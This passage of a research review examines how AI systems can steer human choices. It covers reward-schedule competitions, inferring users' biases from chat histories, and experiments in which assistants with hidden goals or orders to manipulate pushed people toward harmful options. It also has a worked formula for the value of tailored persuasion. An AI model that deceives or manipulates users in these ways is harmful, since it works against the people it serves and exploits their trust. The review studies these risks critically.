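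CATIE then did better at steering too. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, concludes that designing rewards with a quantitative model was the most successful approach in the competition. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. Plonsky helped develop CATIE and so had an interest in the result, but the players' choices decided the winner.

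The ranking reverses the one for the simulated Q-learner, on which the CATIE schedule performed worst. This is good evidence that a more realistic model of people in general can improve steering.

But the advantage over a good intuitive design was small. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) compares the best fixed schedule with the team's own winning entries in the dynamic track, and puts the fixed schedule's target share at about 65%. The organizers' result implies that this was the CATIE schedule. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the same researchers, reports that the team's own best fixed schedule reached about 64%, not significantly different from the winner.

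They had designed that schedule without a choice model. It grouped the target option's rewards near the start. It left many of the other option's rewards until the end and placed others just after trials the player had probably won, on the theory that people rarely switch straight after a win. CATIE may have beaten the intuitive entries as a group, but the best intuitive entry came within about a point of it.

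Neither schedule used any information about the player, so a designer can achieve a target share of 64% or 65% by relying only on tendencies that players share.

### An adaptive rule based on patterns

Shani-Narkiss's team tested its fixed schedules on colleagues, who repeatedly said they had worked out the logic. This gave the team the idea for its dynamic entry, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), a set of hand-written rules with no choice model and no parameters fitted to anyone.

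RaCaS rewarded choices of the target in a regular pattern. At first every second choice won, then every third, and the gap gradually grew to every fifth before shrinking again. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until the player had returned to the target and stayed there. RaCaS placed some of the other option's rewards on trials when the target was also due to give one, so a player following the pattern would miss them, and left the rest until the end of the game.

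The researchers entered two nearly identical versions, which achieved target shares of 70.4% and 69.2%, or 69.8% across their 262 players combined. Both versions beat every other entry in either track.

The two claims of victory are compatible because they concern different tracks. The CATIE model produced the best fixed schedule, and RaCaS, a hand-written rule, was the best adaptive program and the best entry overall. The results therefore support the organizers' conclusion about the power of quantitative models for fixed schedules, but not for steering in general. They also don't show that intuition is better than modeling, because RaCaS could react to each player and the CATIE schedule could not.

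Comparing the same team's two designs gives a fairer estimate of what reacting to the player adds. Their fixed schedule raised the target share 14 points above an even split, and RaCaS raised it by about 20, so the fixed schedule achieved roughly 70% of the effect without watching the player. This estimate is rough because the designs also relied on different ideas, but the simulated Q-learner showed a similar gap, at 64% for a fixed schedule and 70% for an adaptive program.

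RaCaS also did about as well as Dezfouli and colleagues' trained adversary, which reached 70% under the same rules with a different sample. The comparison is rough, because chance alone could hide a real difference of three or four points in either direction. This estimate assumes that target shares varied between players as much in Dezfouli and colleagues' study as in Shani-Narkiss and colleagues', where the reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 17 points. Still, the results don't suggest that training a network on hundreds of people's choices gave the adversary a large advantage over a simple rule that reacts to the player.

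That spread also suggests that a model of the individual might help with the players at the low end. On a bell curve with this average and standard deviation, about one player in eight would choose the target less than half the time. RaCaS applied the same rules to these players as to everyone else. A program that recognized them early could have tried something different, but no entry is known to have done this.

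It is less certain that the pattern itself attracted people. Players chose the target side 70% of the time but found about three quarters of their rewards there. The target therefore seemed slightly more rewarding to them, and someone who ignored patterns and followed rewards might also have preferred it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a liking for predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. A useful comparison would be a version of RaCaS that gives rewards equally often but at irregular intervals.

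### What the steered players lost

A player would collect 25 rewards by always choosing the target, or an average of 25 by choosing at random. Better players could collect more by switching to whichever option was about to give a reward.

People who faced RaCaS found about 25.4 rewards on average, no better than chance. Judging by the averages that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report, people who faced the other entries found at least three more. RaCaS was designed to put rewards where players wouldn't look, so they found fewer of them. At one cent per reward the loss was trivial, but it was more than a tenth of what players could win against the other entries.

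Within the RaCaS group, players who split their choices fairly evenly (40% to 60% on the target) found 28 rewards, and everyone else found 24.6. The researchers attribute the lower figure to sticking to the pattern. Some of the difference may instead arise because RaCaS often left many of the other option's rewards until the last trials, so anyone who happened to explore late both won more and ended up with a more even split. The 24.6 also includes players who mostly avoided the target.

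This shows that steering can leave people worse off even when the options are equally valuable and the steerer aims only to influence which one they choose. The steering was not exploitation as defined earlier, because nobody received the rewards that players missed.

The size of the effect probably won't carry over to ordinary decisions. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast it with a meta-analysis of nudges, which are subtle changes in how a choice is presented, such as making one option the default. The average effect of nudges was estimated at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The two numbers measure different things. In the competition, players initially had no reason to prefer either option, and the program controlled everything they learned over 100 choices. A shop or an assistant usually has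 to work against existing preferences, with much less control over what the person sees.

### When a better forecaster reacts less accurately

CATIE accounted for people's choices better than leading rival models and also produced a better reward schedule for steering them. But a model that predicts choices well doesn't always predict accurately how a person will respond when the rewards change, which an adversary needs to know.

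*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* measures prediction and reaction separately, using simulated players whose equations are known. After training several models on the players' choices, it replaces the rewards in each test player's record with another player's and leaves the choices unchanged. It then compares the change in the model's forecasts with the change in the true player's choice probabilities.

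Suppose there are two options, and the new rewards cut the true player's chance of choosing one of them from 90% to 20%, but the model's forecast falls only from 90% to 70%. The forecast fell by 0.2 when it should have fallen by 0.7, so the model's reaction is wrong by 0.5. A perfect reaction would score zero. The players in the results below are guided by rewards and have no separate habit of repeating choices or staying nearby. Lower is better in both score columns.

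| Task and model | Negative log-likelihood | Error in reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Four drifting options: fine-tuned language model | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Four drifting options: recurrent network | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Four drifting options: pooled Q-learning | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Map of 25 squares: fine-tuned language model | 1.95 | 0.37 |
| Map of 25 squares: pooled Q-learning | 2.18 | 0.49 |

In the first task, Q-learning predicted choices least accurately of the three models, but its predictions reacted most accurately to changes in the rewards. The more flexible models could predict well partly by following past choices, which stayed the same when the rewards changed. An adversary trained against one of these flexible models might learn to treat rewards as having little influence on players whose choices depend on them.

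Q-learning had a built-in advantage here, since the simulated players updated their values with the same kind of equation. In the second task, the language model was better on both measures. Neighboring squares had similar payoffs in that task, which this simple Q-learning model could not take into account. The test also keeps the player's past choices fixed, whereas a real player would have chosen differently after different rewards, so it doesn't measure how well an adversary trained on each model would perform. But it does show that the model with the best prediction score isn't necessarily the best one for steering people. The competition avoided this problem by testing each schedule directly on people.

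### A personal model against a pooled one

In the quiz experiment by Musaffar and colleagues, an AI assistant misled teams of three students. The experiment happens to compare a personal model with a pooled one. The assistant did statistically significant damage when it predicted the team's trust with a neural network, but not when it used a short equation.

The equation was the personal model, with separate numbers for how strongly each participant's trust responded to right and wrong answers. The researchers estimated these numbers from the ten honest rounds at the start. The network used the same weights for everyone, and the researchers shuffled the order of the team members during training so that it would treat them interchangeably. It could adapt to a particular team only based on who had recently been right.

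The pooled network also predicted most accurately how participants on teams kept out of its training data would divide their points among the team and the assistant. The equation's errors were larger than those from assuming that everyone would divide their points equally. The values it estimated for each person were of little use because the equation described changes in trust poorly, and ten rounds may have been too few to estimate them well.

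The assistant also benefited from the participants' shared tendency to give it more influence on harder questions. This was sensible at first, because in the honest rounds participants were right on only 36% of the hard questions, while the assistant was right 75% of the time overall. Participants were vulnerable because they reasonably trusted a source that later changed its behavior, so an attacker didn't need to find an unusual weakness in anyone.

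Musaffar and colleagues later replayed the games with several language models, which saw the same right and wrong answers and divided the points themselves. All scored significantly lower in the rounds with the attack, even though the assistant had planned the attack against people. This suggests that the attack didn't need to be closely matched to its victims. But as with the human teams, the greater number of wrong answers could by itself have lowered the scores.

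The researchers believe that the attack would be largely ineffective in the real world. The study is at best suggestive evidence for the value of accurate prediction, because the two assistants also differed in their goals and planning. It doesn't support the idea that steering requires a personal model, since the assistant with personal parameters did less damage. But no team faced a network that also had information about each member's habits, so the experiment can't show how much an accurate model of the individual would have added.

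## What an assistant can learn about a user's biases from conversation

In the quiz experiment, the misleading assistant had ten rounds to measure how each student's trust responded to right and wrong answers. A consumer assistant may have months of a person's messages, but most of that record is free text, and the decisions in it rarely repeat.

### What an assistant has to go on

OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, show how much a consumer assistant could access by the end of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user, has its own computer, can use the apps the user connects, and learns how the user likes to work. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. US Plus subscribers can also approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT.

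An agent like a dot has records of a user's real choices. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of a dot noticing that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and looking for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. These are a company's descriptions of its own product, and they don't show that a dot models a user's biases.

ChatGPT's memory consists partly of short notes saved from earlier conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 of these notes from histories donated by 80 users. Users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of the notes, and it saved the rest without such a request. A language model classified about 52% of the notes as containing psychological information, such as goals, feelings or beliefs. One example describes a user's fear of failure when making major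 career decisions.

An assistant can also infer things the user never mentioned. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) gives the example of a woman who asks ChatGPT to help write a short email requesting sick leave. She doesn't mention her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a language model can plausibly guess all three.

A record of someone's choices in a bandit task is much narrower than their conversations with an assistant, but it is easier to interpret because the choices are repeated and the payouts are known. An assistant may know that a user chose one phone contract over another, but not how the user compared them or which would have turned out better.

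### Why one choice is hard to interpret

A single choice can reflect a person's preferences, beliefs, biases or a slip. Distinguishing between these explanations is called an identification problem.

Suppose an assistant offers a user a pair of headphones for $100, with a full refund if the user returns them within 30 days. The user declines. Four different users could have given this answer:

- **A preference.** The first user values the headphones at only $70.
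- **A belief.** The second would value them at $130 if they were comfortable, and thinks there is an even chance of that. But this user expects the shop to honor only half of its refunds. Buying would lose $10 on average: half of a $30 gain, minus a quarter of $100.
- **A bias.** The third has the same tastes as the second but trusts the refund, so buying would be worth $15 on average. This user declines because of status quo bias, a tendency to stick with whatever happens if they do nothing.
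- **Noise.** The fourth agrees with the third about the headphones and would normally buy them, but tapped the wrong button.

Further offers would produce different responses, assuming the third user's bias is strong enough to outweigh a price cut:

| New offer | Low value | Distrust of refunds | Status quo bias | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same offer a week later | Declines | Declines | Declines | Buys |
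| Price cut to $50 | Buys | Buys | Declines | Buys |
| Nothing to pay until the 30 days are over | Declines | Buys | Declines | Buys |
| Already in the basket, removable with one tap | Removes | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |

The last two offers would be enough to tell the four users apart if nobody made more slips. But if people slip one time in ten, both answers will be free of slips only 81% of the time. Researchers in a laboratory can repeat the questions until the slips average out, but a shopping assistant can't easily do that. Someone who has bought the headphones doesn't need another pair, and someone who has declined four times may stop reading the offers.

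Even if an assistant correctly identifies a user's distrust of a shop, it needs to know how often the shop honors its refunds to tell whether the user is making a mistake. The user is too pessimistic if the shop honors nearly all of them, but declining was sensible if it honors half.

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) found that a language model did not learn ordinary risk aversion and disappointment aversion equally well from a decision maker's choices. Either can lead a person to turn down a gamble. Disappointment aversion is a particular sensitivity to bad outcomes.

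An assistant can ask the user why they declined. The second user could probably explain the problem in a sentence, but the third might sincerely reply that they don't need headphones, since people don't always recognize their own biases.

### Predicting biased choices during a conversation

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the choices of 1,648 people who were talking to a chatbot. Three of the study's six problems tested for a framing effect, in which the wording of the options changes what people choose. In one, 100 people are trapped in a tunnel, and one plan is described either as saving 25 of them or as letting 75 die. The other plan has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The remaining three problems tested for status quo bias. In one of these, an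 assistant professor chooses between two colleges, one of which might be their current employer.

Before the choice, the chatbot asked either easy yes-or-no questions, such as whether the participant liked pop music, or demanding ones that required comparing several artists' fees and ratings and remembering the details. Pilli and Nallur deliberately made this conversation about a different topic from the choice. They then gave language models the transcript up to the choice, along with details such as the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and employment status, and told them to answer as that person. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4.1, the model that best matched people overall:

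| Problem | Problem only | With demographics | With demographics and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Restaurant distance in miles or minutes | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Car or public transport | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Budget allocation | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| College job | 61% | 56% | 53% |

The conversation significantly improved accuracy on transport and investment, the two problems on which GPT-4.1 had done much worse than a coin flip when it was given only the problem. Because each problem had two options, reversing those first answers would have raised accuracy to 66% on transport and 72% on investment, without any information about the participants. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from a better guess about which option people in general prefer.

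Another test supports this explanation. Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text and left the chatbot's side of the conversation unchanged. Accuracy barely changed, so GPT-4.1 was making little use of what the participants had said. Like swapping one person's record for another's, this checks whether the model had learned about the individual, and the result gives no evidence that it had. But it is a hard test of what conversation can reveal, because a few answers about pop music reveal very little about how someone invests.

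The group-level results were better. The researchers tested people for each bias after an easy conversation and after a demanding one, which gave 12 cases. They then checked whether the models' answers showed the bias in the same cases. With a neutral instruction, GPT-4.1 matched people in nine cases, and in the other three it showed a bias that people had not. When it was told to be highly susceptible to biases, it showed the bias in 11 cases and matched people in only seven. The newer GPT-5 matched people in only four cases with the neutral instruction.

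GPT-4.1 also exaggerated most of the effects, and with neutral instructions it predicted poorly how the demanding conversation would change them. Among people, that conversation strengthened two of the three framing effects but did not change status quo bias. Suppose half of participants would choose a plan in the tunnel problem under one wording. Given the observed effects, about 60% would choose it under the other wording after an easy conversation, and 83% after a demanding one.

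An assistant could use this group-level finding without a model of the user. After a tiring exchange, for example, it could present a choice more neutrally, or it could take advantage of the user's tiredness. Pilli and Nallur also conclude that language models can infer a person's susceptibility from earlier dialogue and demographics. Their data don't support this for individuals, because each participant saw only one wording, as in most of the bias experiments used to test digital twins. In the framing study, each participant also made only one of the three choices.

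### Predicting a change of mind

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, gave language models much more relevant conversations. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high.

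Four models then read each transcript and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. The ground truth was the change in the person's own rating, not their later behavior.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Typical error (points) | Average signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
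| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

The correlations were moderate, but the forecasts were of little use for judging how far an individual's ratings would move. People's ratings changed by just under 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of just under 16 points. GPT-4o's error was slightly smaller than that, and Llama's was larger.

Some of the correlation may also come from the first rating, because extreme first ratings tend to be followed by more typical ones, as with the die rolls in the earlier example. Comparison with a forecast based on the first rating alone would show how much the conversation added.

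The signed errors show that GPT-4o's predicted final ratings were slightly too low on average and those of Llama and Gemini slightly too high. DeepSeek's average error was not significantly different from zero. Shen and colleagues interpret these errors as a tendency of GPT-4o to underestimate how much people change and of Llama and Gemini to overestimate it, but the sign depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. If a rating falls by 10 points and the model predicts a fall of 12, the error is −2, although the model overestimated the change.

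Adding each participant's demographics and personality scores made little difference. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and only DeepSeek clearly improved, from 0.38 to 0.42. The models also had an advantage over a persuader, because they could read how the person responded during the conversation. A persuader has to predict which argument will work, which is harder than recognizing that a user has already been won over.

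Detecting manipulative language was a poor way to predict its effect. Shen and colleagues ran the transcripts through four existing methods for assessing manipulation or persuasion, which produced nine scores. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, at 0.14.

### Inferring traits from chat logs

An assistant that could infer stable traits from ordinary conversations might not need to see a user face the same decision repeatedly. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained a small language model to sort users into three levels on each of five personality traits, using a standard personality test as the ground truth.

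The model beat the baseline in several cases but not all. In conversations about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy for extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms, so if the baseline was one in three, the accuracy was about 48%. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the best accuracy was 61%, that longer histories improved accuracy, and that the model predicted conscientiousness poorly.

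Results from interviews are weaker. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared language models' inferences from 555 interviews with people's own answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire. The best model's correlation was 0.05 for the statement about being reserved and 0.17 for the one about finding fault with others. A correlation of 0.17 explains about 3% of the variation between people. The researchers suggest that people rarely reveal negative traits unless a question prompts them to.

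Some traits may be easier to detect because they affect how people use the assistant. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) compared 168 people's answers to a survey about attachment in relationships with 19,930 messages from their ChatGPT histories. People with high attachment anxiety, who tend to worry about being abandoned, depended on ChatGPT more and engaged with it more emotionally. This pattern could help someone find vulnerable users, but an association across a group doesn't show how accurately the pattern would identify individuals.

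An adviser can ask directly about attitudes to risk. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), chatbots interviewed investors to identify their preferences. For investors seeking growth or a conservative income, the chatbots were about 80% accurate, similar to a human adviser. For risk-takers, their accuracy was 40.5% lower than the human's. The chatbots sometimes attributed preferences to investors who had not expressed them.

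Even if an assistant records a user's answer correctly, that answer may later change. *One Size Fits None* (2026) notes that investors overstate their tolerance for risk when markets are rising and understate it after losses. The language models it tested still based their investment advice mostly on the client's stated risk tolerance and largely ignored circumstances such as age, income and how soon the client would need the money.

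Susceptibility to persuasion is closer to what a manipulator would want to know. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) studies it in online discussions. A language model receives some of a person's past posts, an opinion the person has expressed and somebody's reply, and predicts whether the reply changed the person's mind. In the test data, posts had an average of 2.5 successful replies and 35 unsuccessful ones, so always answering "no" would be right about 93% of the time. A useful model has to identify the rare successes, and do so better with the person's own history than with someone else's.

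### Comparing what people say with what they do

Most of the trait studies checked their inferences against questionnaires. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead compared predictions with the same people's recorded decisions. Forty-two people at a Chinese university each played a six-round game with five different AI agents. In every round, the person could talk with the agent before both decided whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each earned two points, but a player who betrayed a cooperative partner earned three and left the partner with nothing.

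Eight language models predicted each decision from the conversations, the two players' earlier decisions, or both. Each model's score was how often it rated cooperation as more likely in a round where a person cooperated than in a round where a person didn't. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Information given to the models | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversations only | 0.70 |
| Earlier decisions only | 0.80 |
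| Both | 0.79 |

The conversations were informative, but they did not detectably improve predictions once the models had the person's earlier decisions. One reason was that the models gave too much weight to promises. When people announced a choice they had not made earlier in that game, they followed through 40% of the time, but the models' average forecast after reading the conversation was 69%. Reading a round's conversation raised accuracy from 76% to 95% when people did what they had said, but cut it from 65% to 17% when they did not.

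The models also missed differences in how people responded to particular agents. People cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with an agent designed to be agreeable and 54.5% with an extraverted one, but the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. Someone planning to influence a user would need to predict this kind of difference, because an assistant's designer can control its manner.

Zhang and colleagues' study directly tests whether conversation helps predict what the same person does next. It doesn't test whether conversation reveals a bias, because breaking a promise in this game can be a sensible way to earn more points. To test whether conversation reveals an individual's framing effect, researchers would have to infer the effect from a person's conversations and then measure that person's choices under both wordings, several times and with different problems.

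Agents that handle money could learn from transactions, which require less interpretation than conversation. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested language models on predicting real users' trades from their earlier behavior. A modest history often provided much of the benefit of personalization. When a model first condensed the history into a short profile, very long histories could make its errors larger, probably because the profile reduced very different kinds of behavior to a few categories. Giving the model the past trades directly produced steadier gains. The saved notes that Dash and colleagues studied are also condensed, so an assistant that relied on them alone could lose details of past choices that would help it predict the next one.

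## How much assistants gain by targeting individual weaknesses

Knowing a user's weaknesses helps an assistant steer that user only if the assistant then says something more effective than what it would say to everybody. To measure what tailoring adds, an experiment has to compare two assistants with the same goal, one with information about the user and one without. Comparing a tailored assistant with a neutral one measures the combined effect of steering and tailoring.

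### Steering towards a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Some asked about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with four options, one good and three harmful. One version of the assistant was designed to help. Another had the hidden goal of earning points, with 100 for moving the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics.

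Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The table shows how often they switched to a harmful option:

| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(In the paper's abstract, the first two purchase figures are 35.8% and 62.3%.) The hidden goal had a large effect, and the list of tactics did not increase it. Most participants still described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

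All three assistants, including the helpful one, had the participant's scores on a short personality test, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of tailoring. The situations were also hypothetical. Participants played a customer with a fixed budget choosing among unbranded products, so they had few preferences of their own to defend.

Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to steer. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches in the purchase problems (p = 0.03). This evidence is weak because the researchers examined many traits, and one such result could easily arise by chance.

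*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to move each person towards one side of a policy question, one of two investment funds or one of two health supplements. In one condition, the researchers gave it only this goal and told it not to deceive. In another, they told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. A comparison group read cards that favored one side instead of talking to an AI.

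The paper's counts give the share of people who switched sides, among those who had started out opposed to the goal:

| Topic | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Conversation was much more effective than cards in finance, but in health only the AI told to manipulate did better than the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

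Effects on spending were smaller. In finance, 62% of people who had talked to the manipulative AI staked some of a bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. Neither AI condition significantly increased donations to a policy campaign or payments for a supplement trial.

In the policy experiments, the AI used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when given only a goal. It changed minds about equally often in both conditions, so the frequency of manipulation was a poor predictor of its success. People moved less towards the goal in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, but this is a correlation, and the AI may have turned to those appeals with people who were already resisting.

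Akbulut and colleagues tested an AI that had no information about participants except what they told it in the chat, and left highly personalized manipulation to future work. Their results and those of Sabour and colleagues show that an assistant can influence many people without a detailed model of each one.

### What personal information adds

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 debate people online. GPT-4 changed its opponents' views more often than human debaters did when it had demographic information about them, but its advantage shrank without that information. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues used ChatGPT to tailor messages to people's personality traits or political ideology. These messages were more persuasive than generic ones and also influenced how much people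 were willing to pay or donate.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages written for a person's demographic and political profile were no more persuasive than untargeted ones.

None of these persuaders had a model of how the person makes decisions. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that most persuasion studies tailor messages to a user's opinions or demographics. Age and party membership may suggest which topics somebody cares about, but they reveal little about whether a discount or a deadline would influence them more.

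By far the largest of these experiments came a year later. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. They tried three ways of using personal information:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the person's own explanation of it, in the prompt.
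- They trained models on earlier conversations together with opinions, explanations and nine demographic and political details.
- They used the same information to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's opinion most. The assistant then sent that reply.

On average, personal information added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes mattered more:

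| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Reward model to choose replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information | 0.4 |

The most effective changes worked largely by getting the model to make more factual claims, and they also tended to make those claims less accurate. This approach works on people in general. By contrast, telling the model to reframe arguments to suit the listener's moral values worked less well than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

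Of these methods, the personalized reward model is the closest to using a choice model for persuasion, because it learned from real changes of opinion. Its small advantage is therefore stronger evidence against large gains than a failed prompt would be. But the "untailored" assistants could also react to what people said during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of additional information about the person. In bandit games, where a program could react to 100 choices and control every payout, an adaptive design beat a fixed one by about six points.

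*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found what looks like a much larger effect. In the study, 240 people ranked three unnamed drug company stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographics and values. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same, so the comparison measures the effect of tailoring alone.

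Tailored arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. They also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking, but the true effect could be modest because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.23 to 3.38. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

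This result may differ from Hackenburg and colleagues' because the stocks were about equally attractive and participants had no history with them, whereas people often have settled political opinions. Less expert participants seemed easier to influence, but that analysis was exploratory. It's unclear how much of the effect came from exploiting weaknesses, because an investor who cares most about security has good reason to want to know a stock's risks, and an honest adviser would probably mention them.

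Matching the AI's manner to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. Similarly, in charitable-giving experiments described in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing an AI's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

Tailoring an appeal can backfire if it doesn't fit the recipient. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two experiments. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

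Personalization might also make people more receptive to whatever an assistant suggests. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 992 people who each had five daily conversations about relationships. One group's assistant had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. None of the assistants had a hidden goal.

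Personalization did not make people feel closer to the assistant or accept more suggestions that were clearly impossible. After the first conversation, people in both personalized groups said they were less willing to follow the assistant's advice than people in the third group did. The instructions to personalize may have made the assistant's manner less welcome. Personal knowledge can't fully explain the difference, because the assistant with memory had nothing to remember yet.

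Exploratory analyses gave two hints that an assistant's memory could pose a risk. People whose assistant remembered them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in a separate task. The amount they revealed about themselves also grew faster over the five days. An assistant that remembers people may therefore gather more information for later tailoring, even if it doesn't immediately become more persuasive.

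A secret experiment on Reddit could have measured how much tailoring adds to persuasion in an ordinary setting, but the released data can't be used to estimate this because they don't identify the tailored comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some comments were tailored to the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had inferred from earlier posts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments that became public.

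### What a better prediction would be worth

The gain from tailoring depends on how well the assistant predicts each person's response. Suppose a shopping assistant can stress either a discount or a deadline. On average, stressing the discount raises the chance of a purchase by 2 percentage points more than stressing the deadline does, but this difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. If it follows a bell curve, the deadline works better on about 42% of people.

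Without personal information, the assistant should stress the discount to everybody. If it can predict the difference for each person, it can switch to the deadline whenever it expects that to work better. Let μ be the average difference (2 points), σ its standard deviation (10 points) and r the correlation between the predicted and true differences. The average gain over stressing the discount to everybody is:

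gain = rσφ(μ/rσ) − μΦ(−μ/rσ)

μ/rσ means μ divided by rσ. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

The formula assumes that the assistant pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, as hierarchical fitting does, so its predictions have a standard deviation of only rσ. Φ(−μ/rσ) is the share of people whose prediction falls below zero and who therefore hear about the deadline. The second part of the formula subtracts the discount's average advantage, μ, which the assistant gives up for each of them. The first part is the benefit of choosing these people by prediction instead of at random.

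With r = 0.2, rσ is 2 and μ/rσ is 1. The curve has a height of 0.242 at 1, and 0.159 of it lies below −1. The gain is 2 × 0.242 − 2 × 0.159, or about 0.17 points. Better predictions are worth much more:

| Correlation with the true difference | People who get the deadline | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 31% | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 37% | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 42% | 3.1 |

Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 multiplies the gain by about nine. At 0.2, the assistant rarely has enough evidence to abandon the tactic that works better on average, and it gains little when it does. Even so, a gain of 0.17 percentage points would mean about 1,700 additional sales among a million customers.

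A correlation of 0.2 is about what digital twins achieved with a person's full record. But the twins predicted answers to questions, while this assistant has to predict the difference between a person's reactions to two tactics. Such differences can be much harder to measure reliably than the reactions themselves, as with exploration in the horizon task.

An overconfident assistant could do worse than one that ignores personal information. Suppose its predictions still correlate at 0.2 with the truth and vary as widely as the true differences, but it treats them as accurate. It would then stress the deadline to 42% of people instead of 16%. On average, it would do about 0.06 points worse than if it stressed the discount to everybody.

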